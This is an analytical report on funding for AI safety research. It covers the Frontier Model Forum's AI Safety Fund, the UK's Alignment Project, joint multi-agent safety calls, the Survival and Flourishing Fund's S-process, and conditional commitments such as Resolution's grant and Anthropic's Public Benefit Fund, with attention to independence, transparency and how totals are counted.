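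Records can also go missing when an organisation closes. The new administrator needs the old one's applications, reviewers' scores, progress reports and payment records to answer questions about earlier grants. In a copy of the December 2025 announcement on Longterm Wiki, the Forum mentions the first recipients but links to Meridian's website for the fund instead of a list of its own. Keeping a second copy would be cheap. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 shows that it had no document retention policy then. That was its first year, when it had hardly any staff and no grants to administer, so this is weak evidence of its practice now, but a body that takes over a $10 million fund ought to have such a policy.

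The transfer's main effect was on the fund's independence. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". According to the current page, the Forum manages it directly. Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director, and in 2025 the board consisted of six policy and governance executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's four philanthropic contributors have no seat, so at board level they have less say over the fund than Amazon and Meta, which are not among its listed contributors.

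### Should developers be close to the research they fund?

In its transfer notice on the AI Safety Fund website, Meridian presented the change as an advantage, citing the Forum's close connection to leading developers and its ability to match research funding to new safety priorities. The argument has some merit, because developers often learn of a new kind of attack or dangerous capability before anyone else. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about such vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities among themselves. A grantmaker who hears that several companies have found the same weakness can fund work on it before outside researchers know it exists.

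The case for the other claimed benefit, access to models, is weaker. None of the three calls for the second round offered applicants special access to a model or free computing. From the start, the fund supported research only on deployed models, although the later biosecurity call also allowed work on biological design tools. An outside administrator could have run the same programme with researchers who used the models as ordinary customers. Closeness to the developers would be worth much more if it gave grantees early versions of models, versions with the safeguards removed, or a way to study a model's internal workings.

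The opposing concern is that funders will steer research away from findings that could hurt them. They can do this without suppressing any paper, by choosing which subjects to fund, which is hard to detect because unfunded studies leave no trace. The restriction to deployed models, for example, excluded research on systems that a company uses internally before release. The calls were also limited to technical research, so a proposal to investigate whether OpenAI had honoured its compute pledge would have been ineligible. Both limits have innocent explanations, since outsiders can't normally reach unreleased models and a small fund has to specialise. They also predate the Forum's takeover, so an outside administrator does not by itself prevent a fund's priorities from coinciding with developers' interests.

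Pooling money from rivals gives some protection, because a company's competitors have little reason to shield it from criticism. But all the developers have an interest in avoiding research that would make regulators or customers distrust the whole industry. Pooling doesn't remove that shared interest, and a board of only developers could strengthen it.

The fund does not appear to have avoided research that could produce bad news for developers. It paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and the Forum publicised it even though such a test can show that members' models give dangerous help. Monitoring for scheming could also embarrass developers. But the companies also benefit from tests for biological and cyber misuse, which they need to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. A grant for work that the developers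 clearly didn't want would be the strongest evidence of the fund's independence, but none of the second-round titles is an obvious example.

### Testing the safeguards

Several ordinary safeguards could reduce the risk of steering, and the fund has adopted some of them at least in part.

The simplest safeguard is a written rule that critics can receive grants. All three calls stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. This is a good rule, but outsiders can't check whether reviewers followed it without knowing which proposals they rejected and why. The rule also dates from when Meridian administered the fund. The Forum inherited the applications and has not announced an open call of its own since.

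Published selection criteria let applicants compare a decision with the stated standard. The calls listed eight criteria, including impact, feasibility, ethics and a plan for peer review, but gave no weights. The Forum called the second round "a rigorous review process" without giving scores or naming reviewers. A fund can protect reviewers from lobbying during a round and still name them after the awards.

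Decision-makers should also declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions that affect them. Meridian required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. The Forum's tax return describes a policy for its own board, under which directors sign an annual statement and some disclose financial interests and family relations. The main problem remains that every company appointee on the board has an open conflict, because the research may study their employer's models. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, but the tax form's test concerns their financial dealings with the Forum, not with the developers. A stronger rule would leave decisions on individual grants to people who work for none of the member companies. In the UK-led Alignment Project, by contrast, a government body runs the selection process.

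Researchers also need the right to publish without a funder's permission. The calls favoured open release and asked applicants to justify any restriction on grounds of safety or privacy. The grant agreement matters more than this preference, since only its terms would show whether a developer may see a draft early, delay it or demand changes. The Forum is also funding a separate laboratory study, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, on whether AI helps novices with biological work. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* of June 2025, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will decide whether and when to release the results. This is a reasonable model for dangerous findings because the companies do not make the decision, although the board's independence depends on who appoints it.

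Finally, contributors can pay the whole sum in advance, so no company can threaten to withhold its next instalment after an awkward result. Researchers who hoped for another grant would still have reason to please the Forum, but less so when little money remains. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. These projects will test its independence more than the second round did, because its staff or board may now choose the question as well as the researcher. If it invites researchers directly, as Meridian did in 2024, it will have no outside proposals to compare with its own ideas.

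### What outsiders can reconstruct

The record is clearest on the awards, giving the approximate totals of the two rounds, the number of recipients and, for 2025, every project title. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, but the opening letter of the same annual report says that the Forum allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. The larger figure might include administration or another project, but the letter does not explain it.

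The size of the fund is uncertain too. The same annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative, while the December 2025 announcement and the Frontier Model Forum's current page still give the amount as more than $10 million. Before running costs, about $2.8 million was left after the two rounds if contributors paid exactly $12 million, or $0.8 million if they paid $10 million. The Forum's page still listed just two rounds in August 2026.

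The fund's receipts have to be inferred from Meridian Prime's finances. For fiscal year 2023, Meridian Prime filed a Form 990-N, the short return for organisations that normally take in no more than $50,000 a year. Impala, another charity database, puts its revenue for the 2024 filing year at $13.1 million, as does Holdings. This jump just after the fund's launch is fairly good evidence that most of the promised money arrived or was at least firmly committed, since standard accounting rules let a charity record an unconditional promise as revenue before the cash comes in. It doesn't establish the exact amount, partly because Meridian Prime also had unrelated income, including $1 million in general support from Founders Pledge, listed by Cause IQ, and a $211,582 grant for food projects, listed in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Meridian Prime Inc*.

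Payments are harder to trace than awards. An outsider can be confident that SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received at least some of their first-round money, because both finished their projects. For the other grants, the Forum's reports do not show how much money the recipients have received or whether any grant ended early. Second-round projects that began when the Forum made the awards should finish around the end of 2026.

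The fund's overheads are also unknown. Impala puts Meridian Prime's operating budget at $1.9 million, but that covers all of its work. Administration made up 42 percent of the Forum's spending in one of the two years in its annual report and 35 percent in the other. These percentages can't be applied to the fund because they describe a small organisation with annual revenue of $2 million to $3 million, mostly before the Forum took over the grants.

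Meridian said in April 2024 that it would publish research outcomes on the fund's website. The Forum's 2025 reports describe two: the virology test and a Nemesys Insights collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025 the prompts were awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous, and six months later the annual report still described them as forthcoming. A delay is understandable for such material, but the Forum could publish the date and result of the review without releasing the prompts.

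The Forum's next tax returns should resolve some of the financial questions. The Forum signed its return for the year to June 2024 in February 2025, about seven and a half months after the year ended. At the same pace, the return covering the second-round awards would be ready around February 2027.

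## The Alignment Project, 2025 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which is larger than the AI Safety Fund. The institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and put the total at £27 million in February 2026, after OpenAI and others joined. It published its application guidance, cost rules and a model grant agreement, so outsiders can follow the selection process and payment terms closely, but the contributions are much harder to trace.

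Even the launch sum was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million and compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. But £15 million was about a quarter of the £59 million budget of Safeguarded AI, a separate project run by ARIA, a British research agency that also joined the coalition.

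### Whether the totals include cloud credits

The UK government's launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, listed grants, up to £5 million in AWS credits, and venture capital from private funders. It gave the total only as "over £15 million". If that included all the credits, little more than £10 million was left for everything else. If it excluded them, the whole package was worth at least £20 million, assuming the maximum credits.

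The Alignment Project's compute credits appear to have come on top of its £15 million in grants. The best evidence is the AI Security Institute's answers to applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute said it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In a separate answer, it mentioned a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers".

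In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced £12 million in additional funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other £6.4 million must have come from Microsoft, the other new partners, or existing members who gave more. Microsoft sells cloud computing and could have contributed credits instead of cash. The UK government's press release that month, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gave neither the amount nor the form of Microsoft's support. The institute wrote that the funding supports "the people, time, compute and collaboration" that researchers need. "Compute" could refer to credits, but researchers can also spend their grants on cloud computing under the institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

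The number of awards does not show whether February's £27 million total includes AWS's £5 million in credits. Sixty grants would average £450,000 if the total were all cash, or about £367,000 if £22 million were cash, and both averages are well within the published range. The launch total was probably all money, but the February total may include some credits, so it is not safe to add AWS's £5 million to the February total or subtract it.

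### Who holds the money

The £27 million does not seem to sit in one account, and Canada is the clearest example. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each get up to $165,000 a year through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a research organisation. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute whose fellows lead two of the projects, also names CIFAR's programme as the source of their grants. At the maximum rate, the four projects would cost $660,000 a year, so CIFAR's $1 million would last about 18 months. Canada's partners therefore joined the British-led process but pay their own researchers, so in this respect the Alignment Project is more a shared selection process with several budgets than a single pooled fund.

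The British government's grants come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent ministry. DSIT's published model agreement covers only these grants.

OpenAI fixed its contribution in dollars, at $7.5 million. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs research programmes for donors, "is supporting the grant's administration". This refers only to OpenAI's grant, not the whole £27 million. It could mean that Renaissance holds the $7.5 million and pays researchers, or only that it helps with the paperwork. The difference matters because a researcher who signs an agreement with Renaissance would not automatically come under DSIT's audit rules. The institute also lists Renaissance as a new partner in the project, but does not say whether Renaissance added its own money.

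| Contributor | Amount in the announcements | How it reaches researchers |
|---|---|---|
| British government | No separate figure | DSIT pays the researchers' host institutions |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant |
| AWS | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits |
| CIFAR and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $1 million | CIFAR's own research programme |
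| Private investors | No figure | Investment in exchange for shares |
| Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and others | No figures | No details, although Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide compute |

The amounts in the table add up to about £11 million, or two-fifths of the £27 million, even with AWS's credits counted at their maximum. The British government's share is the most surprising omission, since it is public money.

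OpenAI's contribution came late enough to limit its influence over which projects were chosen. Full proposals were due in October 2025, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that its grant would pay for more of the "already-vetted" projects in the current round without affecting the selection process. At an average of £450,000 per grant, £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects. There is a fairly good case that the money would fund research that would not otherwise have happened, because the institute had already reviewed the proposals and would have had to turn more of them down. That case relies on OpenAI's own account and assumes that no other funder would have stepped in.

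### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Under the UK AI Security Institute's guidance, applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the research problem, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier outputs. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, non-profit or company, which ruled out most PhD students as lead applicants, but the institute offered to match independent researchers with a host organisation.

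The institute judged these forms by five criteria:

- relevance to the project's aims
- feasibility
- innovation
- "actionability", meaning that the work should have clear outputs that others can use
- the ability of the team to deliver with the resources it requested

A proposal had to pass all five, so a brilliant idea could not make up for an unrealistic plan.

Reviewers were scheduled to read the 800 or more applications in one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025. That would be nearly a million words if every applicant used the full word allowance. They shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight, and 60 of those, about three in five, won grants. The short form was therefore by far the harder stage to pass, and the institute gave no individual feedback to applicants who failed it. Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 funded projects are in only eight.

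Each shortlisted applicant then worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who advised on the scope, methods, risks and budget of the proposal. This was a sensible use of staff time because the institute wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment. A mathematician or economist may have a useful idea without knowing which version of the problem matters for AI.

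Sponsors could become advocates for proposals they helped to write, so the institute kept them off the panel that assessed the full applications. That panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. But sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest, the stage at which most applicants were rejected, and they hold monthly calls with the funded teams. A sponsor who helped to design a project may be slow to report that it is failing.

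Each funder could also apply its own criteria, so a proposal that satisfied the panel might still have appealed to only some funders, or to none. The February announcement does not match funders to projects, so readers cannot tell from it how often this happened. The institute told companies that they might receive investment in exchange for shares, instead of the grant a university would get.

The institute's three example projects show how varied the portfolio is. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Part of their work is about what an AI system should remember and forget.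 Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of current methods. They plan to run it "at meaningful scale", so they will need far more compute than the economists.

LawZero's grant raises a question about conflicts of interest. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. So does Zico Kolter, who is also on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer. None of this is evidence of favouritism. The institute said the advisers would guide the direction of the research, not choose grants, and promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. But in February the UK government described the project as "led by" the advisory board, which made the advisers' role less clear. The institute's announcement identifies Bengio as LawZero's founder but doesn't mention that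 he advises the programme. If he took no part in the decision, the institute could have resolved the question by saying so.

The process took longer than planned. The institute had intended to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. The UK government dated the awards to February 2026, although some applicants may have heard earlier. The awards came a little over five months after the first deadline, about half as long as applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited.

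### The price of payment in arrears

Under the model agreement, DSIT pays a monthly claim only after the recipient has completed that month's work and paid for it in full. Recipients must submit the claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. The payment clause sets no deadline for approval.

For example, a team might have a £300,000 grant, spend £50,000 a month for six months from March, and claim its March costs in mid-April. If DSIT approves the claim at once and takes the full 30 days to pay, the money arrives in mid-May. By then the team has also paid for April and has covered £100,000 itself, a third of the grant. If approval takes three weeks, the money arrives in early June, and the team has had to cover £150,000.

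A university can easily cover its costs while it waits for DSIT to pay, but a small group probably can't. Borrowing is also awkward, because recipients need DSIT's written consent to borrow in connection with the grant, and the cost guidance has no category for interest on the loan. The guidance also excludes contingency costs. An advance, if the institute agrees to one, would be a single payment. For a very small team, the best solution may be a larger host organisation willing to pay salaries until DSIT's money arrives.

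The other terms add to the risk of hiring people for a project. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, and DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of dismissing staff. DSIT can also cut the grant after a monthly review. The institute recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole. Four months is barely enough time to recruit someone, but the institute told applicants that they could include recruitment in their timetables and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone.

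In return, DSIT gets very good evidence about spending. Recipients must be able to produce invoices and receipts, and the cost guidance requires "a full audit trail" for staff time. Each year an independent auditor must confirm that the grant was spent on the agreed work. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, can inspect the records for seven years after the agreement ends. If a recipient breaks the terms or makes too little progress, DSIT can demand some or all of the money back. The published template agreement still contains a drafting comment beside the list of defaults, so the signed agreements may differ in detail.

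The evidence about the research is weaker. Milestone reports, calls and a final report that the UK AI Security Institute checks against the agreement can show that a team is doing what it promised. Acceptable deliverables include papers, code, experiments and prototypes, but a team could produce everything on its list and still find out nothing important. The agreement also forbids recipients to change the funded activities, although DSIT may change them or revise the performance measures. A mathematician who discovers in the second month that the original question was the wrong one would therefore need the government's approval to pursue a better one.

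These controls cover the money that goes from DSIT to the researchers. They do not show whether the other contributors have paid what they promised, or apply to grants that partners make on their own terms. Monthly expense claims also contain little information about donated cloud credits, because DSIT does not reimburse contributions in kind. Records of those credits would have to come from AWS or the researchers.

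Recipients agree in advance that DSIT may publish their grant agreements, with confidential information removed. Publishing them could reveal the amount, schedule and expected results of every project that DSIT funds. Recipients must also acknowledge DSIT's support in anything they publish about the work, so readers can search for the papers.

A government funder has its own ways to put pressure on researchers. DSIT can declare a default if a director or employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute", a phrase vague enough to worry someone whose findings embarrass the government. The institute also told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project. Under the standard agreement, the recipient owns the results, which helps, but a researcher would want written confirmation of the right to publish before starting.

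### From "available" to "awarded", and the missing second round

In February 2026 the UK government announced that over £27 million was "now available" for alignment research. In June the AI Security Institute still described the Alignment Project as a fund of over £27 million. By August the institute reported on its *The Alignment Project* page that the first round alone had "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects.

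The new claim is plausible, because the UK government had described the money in February as "backing some 60 projects" and OpenAI had intended its grant for the first round. But the figure is identical to the size of the fund, so whoever updated the page may have mistaken that for the sum of its grants. A list of projects with the amount granted to each would show which is right. In either case, researchers had not received £27 million by August. DSIT pays in arrears, so a DSIT project that began in March could have collected only part of its grant by then, and some of the partners' projects may run for two years.

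In February 2026, the AI Security Institute and the UK government both said that applications for the second round would open in the summer. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* page still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. In August, the institute wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on that page.

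If the first round used the whole £27 million, the second may not have opened for lack of money, because it would have needed new contributions. The institute may also have lacked staff time, since it had just provided sponsors for 101 proposals and now has to read monthly reports from the projects it funds. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The institute had promised a date for the second round but no amount, so no contributor broke a pledge when it did not open.

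Researchers who had planned to apply lost the most. In 2025 the institute had told its more than 740 unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and 41 of them had already spent weeks working with a sponsor. Some might have turned to the institute's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still described that fund in May 2026. The fund concentrates on security problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, so it would not suit much of the theoretical work that the Alignment Project supports. The institute does, however, ask for research that would not happen without the fund's money, a test of additionality that is not among the Alignment Project's five criteria.

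A six-month DSIT project that began soon after the February announcement would have finished around the end of August 2026, so some results could exist by now. The institute's August page listed no findings and gave no figure for how much of AWS's £5 million in credits researchers had used. Researchers must send the institute a final report on every project, but the application rules do not require the institute to publish any of them.

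## How several funders divide one budget, and grants with conditions

The Alignment Project's funders shared one application process, but each could score proposals by its own criteria. Funders who pool their money can instead let one panel decide for all of them, or use an algorithm to combine the judgements of several evaluators. These methods can produce very different grants from the same applications.

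### One panel or a shared list

A single panel sees every proposal and spends one budget, so it is unlikely to fund the same work twice by accident. It can also notice that nobody has applied to study an important problem, and invite a researcher to do so. But if members vote or average their scores, a proposal that everyone finds acceptable will usually beat one that half the panel thinks is brilliant and the other half thinks is useless. And if the whole panel overlooks something, no other funder in the pool can correct the mistake.

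When each funder picks from a shared list, a proposal needs only one enthusiastic funder, so disagreement does little harm. A bigger risk is that a useful but unexciting project goes unfunded, because every funder may rank it just below its favourites or expect another to pay for it. Two funders may also want the same project, so they need to compare their choices before making offers.

A joint call from June 2026 appears to work this way. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, invited proposals on multi-agent safety, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Multi-agent safety deals with what can go wrong when many AI agents from different organisations negotiate and trade. The partners offered a total of up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent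 AI safety research* (2026). Researchers could ask for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million, so the full sum would pay for ten of the largest projects.

Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that the supporting parties will consider proposals jointly, and that "the specific party or parties" funding a project may add their own terms. In the call, the partners did not name a panel, give a voting rule, or say how much of the $10 million each would provide. One partner, Google DeepMind, builds the kind of agents that the research may examine, so the worry about developers steering research applies here too.

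Applicants had to write a budget before they knew which funder might pay for it. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as administration and buildings, to 10 percent of an award, and the call lists no such limit for the other funders. The safe choice was to budget within Schmidt's limit, even though another funder might have paid more. The partners also asked whether companies were unlikely to solve the problem without a grant. This only partly tests additionality, because it excludes work that companies would do anyway but not work that another philanthropist would fund.

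### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed. This method is relevant here, although the fund is philanthropic and not a developer's commitment. The fund estimated that it would distribute $8 million to $12 million in the second half of 2021, when Tallinn was its largest funder.

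In each round, the funders agree on six "recommenders" to read the applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Each recommender enters a marginal value function for every project, a curve that shows how much the next dollar would be worth at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, because a project's first $50,000 might pay for its only researcher, while its fifth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office.

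The funders also enter curves, which describe how much they value letting each recommender allocate the next dollar, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. Three funders took part in that round, and each could trust different recommenders. An app then simulates the grants that would result from all these curves. Recommenders and funders discuss the results over several meetings and adjust their curves, and the funders make the final decisions.

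Suppose, as a simplified example, that one funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Anna and Ben, equally. They take turns giving $50,000 to the project where each thinks it would do the most good, counting everything the project has already received. They have three requests to consider: $200,000 for a theory project, $200,000 for a training course, and $100,000 for a project to build safety tests. The table shows how much each evaluator values successive blocks of $50,000.

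| Project | Evaluator | First block | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Anna | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Theory | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests | Anna | 6 | 1 | – | – |
| Tests | Ben | 7 | 2 | – | – |
| Course | Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Course | Ben | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The allocation then takes six steps.

| Step | Evaluator | Two best remaining options | $50,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
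| 1 | Anna | Theory 10, tests 6 | Theory |
| 2 | Ben | Course 9, tests 7 | Course |
| 3 | Anna | Theory 8, tests 6 | Theory |
| 4 | Ben | Tests 7, course 6 | Tests |
| 5 | Anna | Theory 5, tests 1 | Theory |
| 6 | Ben | Course 6, tests 2 | Course |

Theory ends up with $150,000, the course with $100,000 and the tests with $50,000. At step 5, Anna would have funded the tests, but Ben already had. Another $50,000 for them was worth only 1 to her, so she gave the $50,000 to theory instead. The method avoids most duplicate funding this way, without negotiation. If the funder trusted Anna more and gave her the sixth step as well, theory would get $200,000 and the course only $50,000.

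Taking turns also keeps evaluators from gaining influence by using larger numbers. If the algorithm picked the highest number in the first table, an evaluator could control the budget by multiplying every score by ten. Instead, the algorithm compares each evaluator's scores only with that evaluator's other scores, and the funder decides how much each evaluator may allocate.

Now suppose Anna and Ben vote instead. Each supports any project whose first block they value at 5 or more, and a project needs both votes. Only the tests pass, and they can use at most $100,000, so $200,000 is left over, although each evaluator knows of an excellent project. The grants' total value falls from 30 under the S-process to 7 by Anna's own valuations, and from 23 to 9 by Ben's.

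Requiring both votes is harsh, so a fairer comparison might be a panel that averages the scores for the first block and funds requests in full, starting with the highest average. The tests average 6.5, theory 5.5 and the course 5. The tests then get $100,000 and theory gets $200,000, which leaves nothing for the course, Ben's favourite.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund. Strong support from one person can therefore count for more than mild support from everyone. This makes sense for research, where a few projects may account for most of the value and experts often disagree about which ones. It works less well for projects that could do harm, because the one enthusiast may be the one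 who missed the danger. The main protection against this is that the funders make the final decision.

Evaluators can also game the algorithm. Suppose Ben guesses that Anna likes the tests and falsely enters zero for them. He then gives all three of his blocks to the course, and Anna pays for the tests at step 5. The tests still get their $50,000, but the course gets $150,000 and theory only $100,000. By Ben's true values, his total rises from 23 to 27. Discussion makes this riskier, since Anna may ask why he sees no value in the tests. A funder who notices may also trust him less in the next round.

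The method also takes a lot of work. Six recommenders would have to draw 4,800 curves in total to assess the Alignment Project's 800 applications, so a fund of that size would need a simpler first stage. No algorithm can get a neglected problem funded if nobody applies to work on it or if every evaluator undervalues it.

### Money that depends on a condition

Even after choosing a project, funders may promise only part of the money unconditionally. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and later gifts depend largely on progress. If it funded a two-year project for $1 million in equal parts, only the first $500,000 would be certain at the start, which would make it hard to hire anyone for two years. Schmidt Sciences can pay for several years up front if a university has to secure the whole salary before it appoints a researcher.

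In 2026, Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, awarded a grant to Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", so almost a third of the grant is conditional. The base alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

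Coefficient Giving took six weeks to go from first conversation to confirmed grant, while applicants to the Alignment Project waited about five months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Coefficient Giving had only one organisation to assess. But a single funder also has nobody to negotiate with, which is an advantage of not pooling. The drawback is that one funder decided the whole $160 million, and Resolution does not yet have another funder to fall back on.

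Resolution's hiring condition protects the funder from paying for staff who are never hired, while its compute condition is closer to a reserve, to be spent if the research needs it. Resolution plans to buy access to AI models for automated reasoning and GPUs for small and medium experiments, but not to do large training runs. If it never receives the whole $52 million, recruitment may have failed or the work may have cost less than expected, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the amount alone.

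### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a far larger commitment with much weaker links to safety research. It committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the first 5 percent. Two articles published after Anthropic listed its shares in November describe it differently. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the fund had "received" nearly 850 million shares. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* still describes the 5 percent as a plan.

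Approval is probably not the main obstacle. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the prospectus, that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. If an ordinary vote is enough, the founders can approve the transfer alone. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so they are unlikely to object.

The later additions are much less certain, and the board could make none of them and still keep the promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline share price. UA.News later gave it as the offer price of $83, which puts the first threshold at $124.50. The wording leaves the later thresholds unclear. If each step is 50 percent of the original price, shares that tripled to $249 would have passed four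 steps, and the fund could hold 13 percent of the company. If each step is instead a 50 percent rise from the previous threshold, the shares would have passed only two, and the fund could hold 9 percent. UA.News' description fits the first reading better.

The fund could support safety research through donations to non-profits, but Anthropic has not promised that it will. Anthropic says it does its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and that the fund will let it pursue its mission in other ways. Its examples are large donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

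The fund is also a wholly owned limited liability company, not a charity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that this gives Anthropic flexibility in how it donates money. It also leaves the shares under Anthropic's control after the transfer, so outsiders should count a gift as delivered only when it reaches a recipient. Such a company does not file the public tax return that American charities do. Anthropic has promised a public-benefit report and more detail on governance, which will matter a great deal if they list individual gifts.

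### Checking conditions

A condition is easy to check if it specifies an observable event, a threshold, a deadline and a person who judges the result. The table applies this to the commitments above.

| Money | Condition | Who decides | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years of a Schmidt Sciences award | Progress, among other factors | Schmidt Sciences | Whether it made another payment |
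| Resolution's further $52 million | Hiring and compute needs | Presumably Coefficient Giving | Staff numbers, but Resolution gave no threshold |
| First 5 percent of Anthropic's shares | Stockholder approval | Stockholders | The record of the vote |
| Each further 2 percent | A 50 percent rise in value | Anthropic's board | The share price, but not whether the board will act |

Anyone could check Resolution's hiring condition by counting staff if, for instance, it required Coefficient Giving to release $26 million once Resolution employed 40 researchers, with a deadline of the end of 2027. But a fixed number would tempt Resolution to hire weak candidates as the deadline approached. A vaguer condition may be better for the research, and the funder can make up for some of the vagueness by publishing its decision and its reasons.

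### Counting conditional money

A headline total should give firm and conditional money separately. Resolution's grant is "$108 million, with up to $52 million more", and only the $108 million is firm. American charities likewise leave a conditional promise out of their accounts until they have substantially met the condition. Analysts who think Resolution will probably qualify could reasonably count, say, 80 percent of the $52 million for planning, but not in a published total, because readers can't check the 80 percent.

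When a funder pays conditional money, the sum should move from the conditional column to the paid column so that it isn't counted twice. Anthropic's prospectus describes a commercial deal that works this way. AMD, a chipmaker, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as deliveries of its chips reached milestones. It then bought $2.5 billion when Anthropic went public. Under the contract, that purchase reduces the earlier commitment dollar for dollar, according to Zinner. AMD's total is still up to $5 billion, although someone adding the two announcements would get $7.5 billion.

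Safety grants can produce the same error. Resolution's $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so anyone who adds those grants to Coefficient Giving's will count them twice. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers as the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment, but Anthropic wrote in October that it had already committed that sum before it set up the fund.

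The total should exclude projections. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Berger presented this as a projection, not a commitment, and that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

UA.News' headline figure of up to $156 billion mixes several of these categories. About $80 billion is the Public Benefit Fund's shares, valued at $95 each. Another $23 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic's employees have pledged, and $53 billion is what the company might add to match their gifts. The last two amounts depend on whether employees keep their pledges and on the share price when they do. WFTV reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. TechCrunch's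 interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to groups connected with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Safety researchers may therefore gain more from the employees' pledges than from the Public Benefit Fund, but none of the $156 billion is yet a firm commitment to their work.

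## Judging what the funded research achieved

A funder can confirm a payment in minutes but may wait years to learn whether the research was any good. Nobody can fully test a method for controlling AI systems smarter than people until such systems exist. A study showing that a popular safety method doesn't work may save other researchers months of effort, yet it can look like a failure in a final report. Judging a grant is harder still when credit for the results is shared, or when it's unclear whether the work would have happened without the money.

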